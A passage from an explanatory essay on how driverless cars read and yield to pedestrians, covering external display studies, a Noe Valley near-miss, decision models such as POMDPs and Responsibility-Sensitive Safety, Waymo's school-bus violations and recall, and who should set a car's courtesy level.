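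| Display | Found it clear | Trusted it |
|---|---|---|
| Animated face, with "I am giving way" in a speech bubble | 15 of 23 | 12 of 23 |
| Picture of a car, with "giving way" | 14 of 23 | 16 of 23 |
| Moving light that blinked like an eye | 3 of 18 at most | 5 of 18 |

The researchers emphasise the value of human features, and the face did attract more and longer glances. But both displays that people understood included words, and the one that confused them did not. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the face from that of the text, and the plain picture of a car did about as well. Written words can also be a problem for children and for anyone who can't read the language.

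Of the 43 respondents who had been waiting to cross, only 17 noticed the display before deciding to go, and only 10 said that it had influenced them. People usually said that the car's speed or distance had mattered most. But when the researchers asked what they would expect from driverless cars in future, about 70% of the answers were explicit signals such as gestures, lights or sounds.

### Do displays help people decide?

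Displays look more useful when researchers show them to people and ask about them. In *eHMI for All* (2026), 40 participants took the roles of pedestrian, cyclist and driver in virtual reality. With a display on the automated vehicle, their average trust score rose from 2.97 to 3.72, and their score for how understandable the vehicle was rose from 3.11 to 3.93. Both increases were substantial, roughly three-quarters of the standard deviation (the spread among individual scores). Pedestrians gave higher trust scores than cyclists or drivers did.

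*Impact of eHMI on Pedestrians' Interactions with Level-5 Automated Driving Systems* (2025) reports a survey about cars that need no human driver under any conditions. With a display, 84% of respondents found the car's intention easier to understand and 80% felt safer, but 20% trusted the car less. The proportion who said they would cross immediately rose from 0.65% to 8.5%, probably from one person to 13, since the percentages fit a sample of 153. Faster decisions save time for both the pedestrian and the car if the car really is stopping, but the respondents were only saying what they would do in a hypothetical crossing.

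Both studies probably overstate what a display would do on a street. Participants in virtual reality know they are in an experiment about vehicles, and they aren't in a hurry to get somewhere. Large and colleagues' pedestrians were going about their day, and most crossed before they noticed the display. The Nottingham survey has weaknesses too, since its respondents chose whether to reply and two-thirds of them were aged 18 to 24. But its evidence is more relevant because it comes from people crossing the street on an ordinary day.

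Displays may be useful in a narrower set of cases. *External Human-Machine Interface based on Intent Recognition* (2025) reviews earlier work and finds them particularly helpful when the vehicle is moving slowly or its intention is hard to perceive. They are difficult to time, however. One study it cites found that some pedestrians start looking at the windscreen when the car is about 25 metres away, which at 17 mph leaves 3.3 seconds before the car reaches them. A display that lights up only after the car has visibly slowed adds little information, but if it lights up earlier, people have to trust the message without seeing the car slow down.

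### When people trust a display too much

Overtrust means relying on a display more than its accuracy justifies. Suppose a car yields 98% of the time when its "giving way" message is lit. That is less than the 99% certainty the woman needed in the game of chicken, so she ought to ignore the message and watch the car. But she is unlikely to learn this from experience, because about 36% of pedestrians (0.98⁵⁰) would see the car yield in all of their first 50 encounters with the message.

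A faulty message could come from any part of the car's software. The perception system might detect the woman and light the message, then lose track of her behind a van. Or the planner might reverse the decision to give way because an ambulance is approaching. The pedestrian can also misread an accurate message, for example by taking "giving way" to mean that the whole road is safe.

*External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading* (Kaleefathullah et al., 2022) examined how pedestrians in a simulator develop trust in a display and then misuse it. The Nottingham experiment could not detect overtrust because its car always yielded, so trusting the display was always the right choice. Any study that counts higher trust as a success has the same limitation unless it includes a display that is sometimes wrong. Designers should want trust to rise and fall with the accuracy of the message.

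One precaution is to signal that the car is giving way only when it starts to brake. In the study by Large and colleagues, a researcher switched the display to "giving way" just as the car began to slow, so that the display matched the motion. This prevents the most dangerous kind of error, in which the display signals a stop while the car continues at full speed. It also removes most of the advance notice that a display could have given. I think that trade is worth making, but it limits displays to explaining a movement that the pedestrian can already see.

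Designers must also choose what to show when the car will not stop. *Investigating the Need for Explicit Communication of Non-Yielding Intent through eHMIs* showed 25 people videos of two designs, one conveying this explicitly and the other implicitly, and both did better than a car with no display. The difference matters most when the equipment fails. A broken sign makes people wait unnecessarily if it was designed to light only when the car is yielding, but it looks like permission to cross if it was designed to light only when the car is not yielding.

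Newer designs adapt the message to the person. *External Human-Machine Interface based on Intent Recognition* bases the message on what the system infers about the pedestrian, and *TransCAVE-E* (2026) is a virtual-reality testbed for adaptive displays. An adaptive display inherits the errors of the car's crossing predictor, including its many false alarms on streets where few people cross. A car that announced "giving way" at each alarm would mostly address people who did not want to cross, and they might reasonably learn to ignore it.

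### Standards and the cars now on the road

Pedestrians can't be expected to learn new symbols for each manufacturer. By 2020, Lee and colleagues had reported discussions of this problem at the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, the engineering body SAE and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Large and colleagues made all their displays blue-green because a draft ISO standard, under review in 2024, recommended that colour. Red, amber and green already have meanings in traffic, so a separate colour avoids one source of confusion. But a pedestrian can't tell from the colour alone whether the light means "this car is driving itself" or "this car has detected you", and those call for different behaviour.

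Waymo's robotaxis can already display a pedestrian-yield signal. An encounter in San Francisco in August 2026 shows that such a signal may matter little to someone who is frightened.

### The fallen toddler in Noe Valley

*Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell In Noe Valley* (Maxwell, 2026) relays Ben Fisher's account from the San Francisco Chronicle. On the morning of August 28, Fisher was crossing Sanchez Street at Duncan Street with his two-year-old daughter. A Waymo that had been waiting at a stop sign began to move into the intersection just as she stumbled and fell in the crosswalk. Fisher rushed forward with her stroller and put himself between her and the car, which stopped about 13 feet (4 metres) away. The girl cried, and people on the pavements shouted.

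Fisher said that the car appeared to have detected them both and that it displayed the pedestrian-yield signal. He did not wait to see whether it would stop. "I think my child could have very easily been killed," he told the Chronicle.

Waymo disputes this, saying that its sensors had detected the pedestrians and that the car had stopped before Fisher pushed the stroller in front of it. The company maintains that the car operated safely and would not have hit the girl. It says it is still working on how its vehicles communicate their movements to people nearby.

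Comparing the car's records of its speed, its braking and when the signal came on with video of the stroller could probably settle the disagreement. The 13 feet can't, because the car would have ended up in the same place whether it stopped before or after the stroller appeared. Waymo's claim that the car would not have hit her is physically plausible. Even at 10 mph, a car braking hard can stop in less than 1.5 metres, not counting reaction time, and a car that has just left a stop sign may well be going slower.

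Fisher knew none of this as his daughter fell. He saw a stationary car start to move towards her, and a light on it that signalled the opposite. Like the pedestrians in Lee and colleagues' study, he relied on the car's motion. A similar restart unsettled people at Stanford, though they were adults on their feet. No display could plausibly have made Fisher certain enough to stand and watch, because even a 1% chance of losing his daughter was ample reason to run.

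The episode was reported to Waymo, the police and the city's 311 service, and Fisher said that a passenger in the car had reported it separately. The AI-generated entry in the OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi Deployment Raises Safety Concerns After Near-Miss in San Francisco* (2026) classes it as a hazard, not an incident, because physical harm might have followed but nobody was injured. The entry mentions the distress the encounter caused but does not treat it as enough to make the episode an incident.

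A car that yields 13 feet from a fallen child may have met all its planner's requirements and still have terrified her father. It could have made its plan to yield much clearer by waiting at the stop sign until they had both reached the kerb.

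## What should a machine do when it cannot tell what a bystander intends?

A driverless car often has to act before it can tell what a pedestrian intends. It can carry on, stop, slow down and watch for longer, or ask a remote human operator for help. The best choice depends at least as much on how bad each mistake would be as on the car's estimate of what the pedestrian intends.

### A decision at 0.72

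After the woman at the kerb stepped forward and glanced at the taxi, the estimated probability that she meant to cross was 0.72. For simplicity, this example assumes that everyone who means to cross does so. The penalties below are illustrative and are measured in unnecessary stops.

| Action | Cost if she crosses | Cost if she stays | Average cost at a belief of 0.72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 1,000 | 0 | 720 |
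| Stop | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Slow down | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.92 |

Slowing carries a penalty of 0.2 and reveals her intention while the car can still stop. If she is crossing, stopping then adds a penalty of 1. With these numbers, slowing is slightly better than stopping immediately, and it would be worse only if the estimated probability that she is crossing rose above 0.8.

If slowing leaves a 1% chance of hitting her when she crosses, its penalty in that case rises by 10. The average penalty for slowing then rises to 8.12 when the estimated probability that she will cross is 0.72. Stopping is better whenever the estimated probability of her crossing is above about 0.07.

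The choice therefore depends much less on the belief than on whether slowing works. In the first version, slowing is the best action at every belief from 0.0002 to 0.8, so a car that counted the glance twice, and should have had a belief of 0.63, would still slow. But at a belief of 0.72, slowing remains better than stopping only if it fails for fewer than about one in 9,000 people who cross.

Treating running someone over as only as bad as a thousand unnecessary stops also understates the harm. If it is as bad as a million, and the risk is still 1%, the car should stop for anybody with more than about one chance in 12,500 of crossing, which could mean nearly everyone near a kerb. The sensible solution is to slow earlier and drive more slowly near people, which brings the risk far below 1%.

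### Deciding again a moment later

The table treats the encounter as one choice, but a car chooses again several times a second, and its movements affect what it will know later. Engineers often describe this kind of problem as a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP). The car doesn't know the full state of the world, which includes hidden facts such as the woman's intention. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything about the past that matters for the future. The car has a set of actions, a probability for each way the state might change, and a probability for each observation it might then make. It chooses according to its belief, b:

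V(b) = the minimum over actions a of [C(b, a) + Σ P(o | b, a) × V(b′)]

V(b) is the lowest average cost the car can achieve from now on. C(b, a) is the immediate cost of an action, and the sum covers every observation o that might follow, with b′ as the updated belief. Slowing has an immediate cost of 0.2. There is then a 0.72 probability that the car observes the woman crossing and stops, which adds 1, and a 0.28 probability that it observes her staying, which adds nothing. The total is again 0.92. What the car learns by slowing counts in the calculation only because it lowers the cost of the next decision.

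An exact solution for a real street can't be computed in practice, because every action leads to several possible observations and each of those leads to further actions. *Vec-QMDP* (2026) describes a planner with three possible paths, each of which it can follow unchanged or shift a metre to the left or right. That gives it nine possible manoeuvres, each lasting two seconds. Over eight seconds, these can be combined into 6,561 sequences, without counting the different ways other people on the street might react.

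Bai, Cai and colleagues (2015) showed in *Intention-Aware Online POMDP Planning for Autonomous Driving in a Crowd* that an approximate solution could be fast enough to use. They treated pedestrians' intentions as hidden and ran their planner on a robotic golf cart, where it made about three decisions a second. That is slow for a taxi, which at 17 mph would travel 2.5 metres between decisions.

Newer planners take shortcuts that have drawbacks. The robot in *Beyond Fixed Goal Delivery* (2026) has to intercept a moving target in a crowd. It starts by giving each person's possible destinations equal probability, updates those probabilities with Bayes' rule, and considers only the nearest few people when it plans. It also plans its next movement while carrying out the current one, so it never has to pause, but each movement relies on slightly old observations.

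Vec-QMDP uses an older approximation, QMDP, which assumes that all uncertainty will vanish after the next step. Under that assumption, the woman's intention will become clear whatever the planner chooses, so the planner gives no extra value to a movement that would reveal more about it.

Sometimes the car cannot tell whether a pedestrian is there at all. *Towards Intelligible Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) models a car passing an obstacle that may hide someone, so the person's existence, position and intention are all uncertain. The car then has to slow down as a precaution, before it has any direct evidence of a person. If a child could appear three metres ahead, and the brakes take half a second to start working, a car that brakes hard must already be below about 9 mph to stop in time. At 17 mph, it would reach the child before the brakes started working.

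Much of the testing happens in simulation. *Assistive Decision-Making for Right of Way Navigation at Uncontrolled Intersections* (2025) compares a set of fixed rules with three POMDP planners at simulated four-way junctions. Pedestrians appeared with a probability of 12 to 25%, and about a third of the scenarios were deliberately difficult, with vehicles arriving together, drivers failing to stop or pedestrians intruding. Such a test includes far more difficult situations than ordinary driving would. But simulated pedestrians do only what their program allows, so the test can't show how a planner handles behaviour that nobody thought to simulate.

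### Keeping several futures open

A *contingency plan* starts with a single movement and then branches. In one branch the taxi stops before it reaches the woman, and in the other it drives past her. Both must remain possible until the taxi has more information, so it can delay the decision only while it still has room to stop.

The review *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) divides the methods into reactive and proactive. A reactive car responds once something has departed from its plan, for example by making an emergency stop when a pedestrian steps out. A proactive car prepares for the pedestrian to step out while that is still uncertain. One proactive method, branching model predictive control, optimises the whole tree of possible movements, carries out the first part that the branches share, and then builds a new tree from new observations.

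A branching planner lets the car stay safe without acting as though the worst case had already happened. If the planner had to choose a single path that was safe whatever she did, the car would have to start braking now. A branching plan assumes that more information will be available in a second, so the car can wait until then and brake if necessary.

A branching plan can fail when someone does something its branches don't cover. If they cover only an adult who crosses at walking pace and an adult who waits, a child sprinting after a ball may arrive too soon for either plan to work. Delaying the decision also makes the car hard for the woman to interpret, as late braking does. Slowing a little at the start keeps both branches open for longer and gives her some indication of what the car will do.

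### Moving in order to find out

Slowing is informative partly because the woman reacts to it. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, built a planner that looks for movements with this effect. In simplified form, it scores each one as:

score = H(belief now) − H(belief after the response) + λ × progress

H is *entropy*, which measures uncertainty in bits. It is 1 bit when two possibilities are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. A belief of 0.72 has an entropy of 0.86 bits, and a belief of 0.95 has an entropy of 0.29 bits. λ sets how much the car's progress counts relative to information.

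In one example, the car nudges into a human driver's lane to test whether the driver is paying attention, since an attentive driver will react and a distracted one may not. Like the later planner that inched forward at an intersection, this car's planner learned more by acting than it could by just watching, both in simulation and in a study with human participants.

A planner like this can assign value to information that wouldn't change its decision. If slowing leaves a 1% chance of hitting the woman, the taxi should stop whether its belief is 0.72 or 0.95, so a manoeuvre that only raises the belief from one to the other is useless. The POMDP equation avoids this mistake because it gives information value only when it improves later decisions.

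I also doubt that cars should use the lane-changing trick on pedestrians. Rolling towards a crossing to see who hesitates will mostly identify people who are easily frightened, and the father in Noe Valley could not have known how far such a movement would go. Slowing down is a gentler test. It invites the woman to cross, so her response may differ from what she had planned. But her response shows what she will do when a car makes room for her, which is more useful than her original plan for avoiding a collision.

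### When a person stops fitting the model

Every method so far relies on a model of how people behave, and some people won't fit it. In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (2018), Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues had the robot monitor how well its model predicted a person's movements. They used the noisy-rational model, in which β measures how reliably a person picks the better action. The robot keeps a probability distribution over β and updates it as the person moves, rather than using a fixed value.

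For example, suppose the robot considers two values of β, 0.5 and 3, equally likely. A person then does something the model rates as the worse of two options. The probability of that is 38% if β is 0.5 but only 5% if β is 3, so the probability of the lower value rises from 50% to nearly 90%. The robot's estimate of the chance that the person will make the better choice next time falls from 79% to 66%. Over several steps, its forecast of where they will walk spreads out, and the robot keeps further away.

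The researchers demonstrated the method with a small drone flying near a person. Their motivating example is someone who walks around a spill that isn't in the robot's model. A robot with a fixed, high β keeps predicting that the person will return to the direct route, and may fly into the space they are about to enter. The adaptive robot's model can't account for the detour either, but the robot lowers its confidence in its forecast. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) builds on this work with the aim of speeding up the calculation.

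Confidence-aware prediction has limits. The robot becomes cautious only after a person does something odd, so it gets no warning from a child who stands quietly behind her father and then bolts. In a crowd, wide forecasts also make the robot freeze. The method therefore suits a quiet street with one erratic pedestrian better than a packed crossing.

### Asking a person

Remote assistance is too slow when someone is about to step off the kerb. A car that has already stopped can wait for an answer, but it risks getting a wrong one.

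At about 7:55 on the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so oncoming drivers had to stop too. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that an empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed in the lane beside the bus. The Waymo sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed on the Waymo's side of the road, and an agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo drove past the bus with the stop arms still extended, and the car behind it followed. There was no crash.

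The Waymo did the right thing until it got its answer. It didn't need to know what any of the children intended, because the signals require drivers to wait regardless.

A safer design would treat the agent's reply as evidence that might be mistaken. For example, if the car was 90% sure the signals were active, and agents answer such questions correctly 98% of the time (both figures are invented), a "No" lowers the probability that the signals are active to 0.9 × 0.02 / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98), or about 0.16. If passing a bus with active signals does 10 units of harm on average, since most such passes hurt nobody, and waiting does 1, then going ahead has an expected harm of about 1.6, and the car should stay where it is.

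A second "No" from another agent would reduce the probability to 0.004, which is low enough to proceed. This figure assumes that the two agents make mistakes independently, which may not be true if both are watching the same poor video.

The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. The headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) overstates the board's findings, because the board had published only preliminary facts. "Human error" also ignores the system's design, which allowed one wrong word to set the car moving.

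### Why Waymos were passing school buses

Waymo's cars had been passing stopped school buses since the previous autumn, and the first cause the company found was a faulty inference about other road users. Waymo described this cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

The cars are designed to avoid getting in the way of buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025, in wide use by mid-September, changed how the cars predicted others' intentions. After that, some cars that were stopping for a school bus wrongly inferred they were blocking it or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the way.

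The first event that Waymo traced to this change happened on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then continued before the stop arm had folded back. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), a Waymo in Atlanta approached a stopped bus from a side street on the same date, paused, and drove around the front of the bus near students getting off. It then continued down the other side past the stop arm. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October.

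Waymo installed a fix in all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The new software does not prioritize clearing the way for other vehicles over staying stopped for a school bus with its lights flashing or stop arm out. That is surely right, since the signals already determine what a driver must do and a guess about what the bus driver wants shouldn't override them. On 10 December the company filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles, all already updated. It knew of 12 related citations and no collisions.

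The Austin school district had counted 19 violations by then. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that in one of them, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street. *Waymo recalls robotaxi software after school bus safety failures* (Wessling, 2025) covers the district's complaint that five of the 19 happened after Waymo said it had dealt with the problem.

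The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while students were being picked up and dropped off. On 24 November an NHTSA official, Topka (2025), asked the company in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether it had done so or planned to. Waymo refused, according to the safety engineer Phil Koopman in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*. He points out that Waymo could also have put safety drivers in the cars or used school bus tracking apps to avoid the buses. The district's request applied the rule of stopping when unsure to a whole fleet for a few hours a day, which seems reasonable to me while nobody knew whether the fix worked.

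The January incident came about two months after the fix, and another followed two days later, involving a bus on a special-needs route. The first seems to have had a different cause from the one in the recall, since the car sent a query about the signals and moved after receiving a wrong answer. A rule that makes the car wait for active signals does not help if the car has classified the signals as off.

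Both federal investigations are still open. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA replaced its earlier inquiry with a recall query, covering 2,895 Waymos, to assess whether the fix was adequate. Most of the incidents the agency identified took place after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said every car had been updated. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that the total is confidential. Opening a query does not mean the agency has found that the fix failed. Waymo says it has greatly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and has received no citations since March. Koopman expected the NTSB's final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would mean 2027 at the earliest.

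Human drivers pass school buses too. Five other vehicles passed the one on East Oltorf Street, and School Bus Fleet reports that people committed the vast majority of the thousands of violations the Austin district recorded that school year. But there are far more human drivers than Waymos. Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo's rate of violations was perhaps ten times worse than theirs, while Waymo has maintained that its cars did better than people. Determining which is right would require a count of how many stopped school buses each group encountered.

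### When stopping does harm

In the worked decision, stopping has a penalty of only 1 because nobody is behind the taxi. On 27 August 2026, an empty Waymo stopped on West 8th Avenue in Denver, at a junction with no marked crosswalk or stop sign. A car stopped behind it, and a third vehicle then hit that car and pushed it into the Waymo. Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* (2026) reports that nobody was seriously injured.

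The two human drivers said the Waymo had stopped suddenly for no apparent reason, and one of them had seen nobody crossing. Waymo said it had yielded to a pedestrian who was waiting at a dip in the kerb and then crossed safely. State law requires drivers to yield to pedestrians at such junctions even without painted lines. Police cited the driver who caused the first impact for following too closely, and found no indication that the Waymo was to blame.

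However, a sudden stop can cause harm even when the law would not blame the car, and a planner that ignores the traffic behind it will underestimate that harm. Suppose an abrupt stop in the worked example had a 0.5% chance of causing a rear-end crash with a cost of 100. The expected cost of stopping would rise from 1 to 1.5. Slowing first, which gives the driver behind some warning, would then be clearly better at 0.72. But if slowing left the 1% chance of hitting the woman, its expected cost would be 8.12, and the car should stop despite the risk of a rear-end crash.

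There is little sign that cautious driving has made rear-end crashes common. *Rise of the machines*, a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), found that driverless Waymos were hit from behind 40% less often than cars with human drivers. The study covers crashes serious enough to report to the police. It compares about 50 million driverless miles with human driving in the same places between 2021 and 2024, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). It includes only 64 driverless crashes of all kinds, so the figure for one type of crash is uncertain, and Waymo has since changed how its cars drive. Still, if sudden stops were a major problem, Waymos would probably be hit from behind more often than cars with human drivers.

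Stopping for a long time creates other problems. Earlier that August, according to Axios' *Poll* (2026), a Waymo spent about an hour stuck in roadworks on Denver's Colfax Avenue before stopping in a travel lane. During a power cut in San Francisco, Waymos appeared to stop in junctions and active lanes and caused traffic jams. A stationary car can also get in the way of an ambulance, as The Texas Tribune (2026) reported from Austin.

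A commentary on the power cut by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society discusses what a Waymo does while it waits for remote assistance. The car might keep moving safely or reach a *minimal risk condition*, a stable stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. The concern is that it might instead pause in a live lane where a human driver would not. A car should generally pull over before asking for advice about roadworks, but if it needs advice about a school bus, it has to wait where it is until the stop arm folds back.

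## When should a machine give way to a bystander?

Even when there is no doubt that a woman at the kerb means to cross, a driverless car still has to decide who goes first. It should give way if she has *right of way*, which is priority under the law or settled custom. If she doesn't, the car may still let her cross as a courtesy, although this delays its passenger. If a crossing guard steps into the road and holds up a stop sign, the car has to wait whether or not the woman wants to cross.

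These grounds need separate treatment because not all of them can be traded against the passenger's time. A car can reasonably weigh a four-second delay against a courtesy, but weighing that delay against a firefighter's signal would be a serious mistake.

### Legal priority

In the United States, each state writes its own traffic laws, and many states follow a model text called the Uniform Vehicle Code. In Britain, the Highway Code combines legal requirements, marked by the word "must", with advice, marked by "should". Ignoring the advice is not in itself an offence, but a court can consider it when deciding who was at fault.

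| Where the woman is | California Vehicle Code | Highway Code |
|---|---|---|
| Walking on a marked crossing without lights | The driver must yield | The driver must give way |
| Waiting at the kerb beside that crossing | The duty to yield applies once she is crossing | The driver should give way |
| Waiting at a side road that the car is turning into | The same, even if there are no painted lines | The driver should give way |
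| Crossing in the middle of a block | She must yield to any vehicle close enough to be an immediate hazard | She should wait for a safe gap |

The Californian and British rules differ most at the kerb. In California, a driver's duty to give way depends mainly on where the pedestrian is, which a camera can record. The British advice, in force since January 2022, also covers people waiting to cross, but not someone waiting for a friend beside a zebra crossing. A driverless car in Britain therefore has to infer whether a pedestrian at the kerb intends to cross before it can tell who should go first.

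In the Toronto videos that Rasouli and colleagues collected, 898 pedestrians seemed to want to cross but did not cross in front of the car. If they had been standing at British zebra crossings, drivers should have given way to nearly all of them.

The 2022 changes also introduced a hierarchy of road users, with pedestrians at the top and drivers of heavy vehicles at the bottom. People in charge of the vehicles that can do the most harm have the greatest responsibility to reduce the danger they pose. The hierarchy doesn't give pedestrians priority everywhere, and they remain responsible for their own safety. The law still protects pedestrians who don't have priority. California forbids people to step suddenly into the path of a close vehicle, but drivers there must take due care to avoid anyone who does.

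Britain has also set a general standard for driverless cars. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write a statement of safety principles, aimed at making authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. This is more demanding than matching the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. A careful driver follows the Highway Code's advice, so a car that never stopped for people waiting at zebra crossings would probably fail to meet this standard even if it broke no law.

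The Act became law in May 2024, but most of it needs further regulations before it can work. In June 2025 the government opened a call for evidence on the safety principles and said it aimed to have the full system running in the second half of 2027. It also decided to start a permit scheme for small commercial pilots of driverless taxis and buses earlier than planned, in spring 2026.

### What may a car assume about other people?

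"Careful" is not something a planner can compute. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, tried to turn it into mathematics. All three worked at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance systems. They start from the fact that no car can guarantee it will never be in a crash, because a car boxed in by traffic can't escape a driver who swerves into it. They therefore aim for a car that never *causes* a crash. Their model, *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS), has five rules:

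1. Do not hit the car in front.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Right of way is given, not taken.
4. Be careful where visibility is limited.
5. If you can avoid a crash without causing another, you must.

The first rule becomes a minimum following distance:

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B

Here vᵣ is the speed of the car behind and v_f is the speed of the car in front. The car behind takes ρ seconds to respond and, in the worst case, accelerates at a during that time. It then brakes at b or harder, while the car in front brakes no harder than B. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

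Suppose both cars are travelling at 17 mph (7.6 metres per second), with ρ at 0.5 seconds and a, b and B at 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared. The taxi must stay at least 9.7 metres behind the car in front. If its engineers assume that the car in front brakes at no more than 6 metres per second squared, the required distance falls to 8.5 metres, and the taxi may hit a car that brakes at 8.

The third rule matters most for pedestrians. If the taxi has a green light and the woman walks out against hers, the taxi has priority, but she hasn't yielded, so the taxi must brake if it can. Cars and pedestrians can use priority to plan their movements, but it never entitles a car to hit someone who ignores it.

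A car that follows RSS can still make progress because it is allowed to assume that others will behave reasonably until they show otherwise. For example, it doesn't have to brake at every side street in case a driver runs the stop sign. But someone has to define reasonable behavior, and that definition largely determines how safe the car is.

Suppose someone is hidden behind a parked van, two metres from the taxi's path, and the taxi must have stopped by the time she reaches that path. Its brakes take half a second to start working, and it then slows at 7 metres per second squared.

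| Fastest speed assumed for a hidden person | Time to reach the taxi's path | Highest safe speed for the taxi |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m/s (a brisk walk) | 1.33 s | 13 mph |
| 2.5 m/s (a jog) | 0.80 s | 5 mph |
| 4 m/s (a run) | 0.50 s | 0 mph |

If the engineers assume that a child will walk, then under the model the taxi is not at fault for hitting a child who runs. If they assume that the child will run, the taxi cannot drive past the van. The mathematics is correct in each row, so it can't be used to choose between them. IEEE 2846, an engineering standard published in 2022, lists the kinds of assumption that a safety model should make about other road users, but it doesn't set values for those assumptions.

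The objection is strongest where children are likely to be around. A careful driver near a school expects some of them to run into the road, so a single assumption for every street would not fit the British standard well. RSS allows different values for different places, but those values depend on how much delay a society will accept to protect a child who runs out. That is a political question, and engineers should not settle it alone.

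### Courtesy

Courtesy begins where legal duty ends. In the middle of a block, the taxi could let the woman cross even though she has no priority. Psychologists have a measure of how much people care about others' outcomes, called *social value orientation*. Engineers write it as an angle, φ (phi):

utility = cos(φ) × own reward + sin(φ) × other's reward

At 0° the car counts only its own reward. At 45° it weights both rewards equally, and at 90° it counts only the other person's. At a negative angle, it will give up some of its own reward to make the other person worse off.

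Suppose that braking costs the taxi four seconds and waiting costs the woman six, as in the earlier example of courtesy.

| φ | Utility if the taxi yields | Utility if it goes first | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | −4.00 | 0.00 | Go first |
| 30° | −3.46 | −3.00 | Go first |
| 45° | −2.83 | −4.24 | Yield |
| 90° | 0.00 | −6.00 | Yield |

The taxi's decision changes when φ is about 34°, where its tangent is two-thirds. The courtesy formula of Sun and colleagues has the same two-thirds threshold for λ, with an empty street as the comparison. However, their formula only penalises the car for inconveniencing someone, while a positive φ also rewards it for helping them.

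Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, used φ mainly to understand other drivers. Their system estimates the φ that best explains how a driver moves, then predicts what that driver will do next. It treats the encounter as a game in which each driver makes the best response to the others. The researchers tested it in simulated merges and left turns across traffic, and on recordings of real American highway traffic. Including φ reduced the error in predicted paths by 25%. Sun and colleagues found that their courtesy term also helped explain driving in the same collection of recordings. Human drivers therefore seem to give some weight to each other's convenience.

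Neither result shows how much weight they give to pedestrians. Estimating φ for a pedestrian would also be difficult. A woman who steps back to let the taxi pass may be generous or just afraid of it, and a car that mistook fear for generosity would take advantage of the most nervous people.

Adding up everyone's time can also produce strange results. If three people are waiting to cross, the taxi should yield at any angle above about 13°. But suppose one woman is waiting and three drivers are behind the taxi. Yielding would save her six seconds but delay each driver by four, or twelve seconds in total, so the taxi goes first even at 90°. On a busy road, a car that maximised total convenience might never stop for one person. That is a good reason to give pedestrians legal priority at crossings regardless of how many cars are waiting.

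Stopping for a pedestrian can also be dangerous. If the taxi stops mid-block on a road with two lanes in each direction, it may hide the woman from a driver overtaking in the next lane. American law generally forbids drivers to pass a car that has stopped for a pedestrian at a crosswalk, but mid-block there is no crosswalk to alert the driver, so it may be safer for the taxi to keep moving.

### Who should choose φ?

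When a taxi gives way, the passenger's trip takes longer and may cost more, so there is an argument for letting the passenger set φ. Human drivers already decide whether to stop for someone who doesn't have the right of way.

In *The Ethical Knob*, Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017) explored a similar control that lets the passenger choose how an unavoidable crash should distribute harm, on a scale from altruistic to selfish. In *Autonomous Cars*, Gogoll and Müller (2017) objected to such personal settings. They argue that each passenger has a reason to choose the selfish setting, but everyone does worse if all passengers choose it, so a mandatory setting would serve people better.

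Their argument also applies to delays, and it is stronger for pedestrians. Two passengers whose cars are set to favour them at least inconvenience each other, but the woman at the kerb has no setting to change. A company could sell a "faster" ride that saved time mostly by making pedestrians wait, and the pedestrians would get nothing in return.

The operator also has an interest in how often its cars give way. If courtesy added five four-second stops to each of Waymo's 400,000 weekly rides, the fleet would spend about 2,200 more hours a week on the road. The company will therefore probably prefer a lower φ than pedestrians would, unless it loses customers or permits because its cars are rude.

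It would probably be fairest for a public authority to set a minimum φ, let operators go above it, and require them to publish the values they use. A city might want a high φ outside a hospital and a lower one on a main road. A passenger who isn't in a hurry could reasonably ask the car to give way more often, but has no right to give away the time of the drivers behind. Some people will exploit a car that always gives way, so even a generous authority has a reason not to set φ at 90°.

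### Why an official's gesture binds

A firefighter waving a taxi past a hose has authority over it, although she is not its principal. The law lets her direct every driver within a limited area and for a limited purpose, and an automated car has to comply for the same reason a human driver would.

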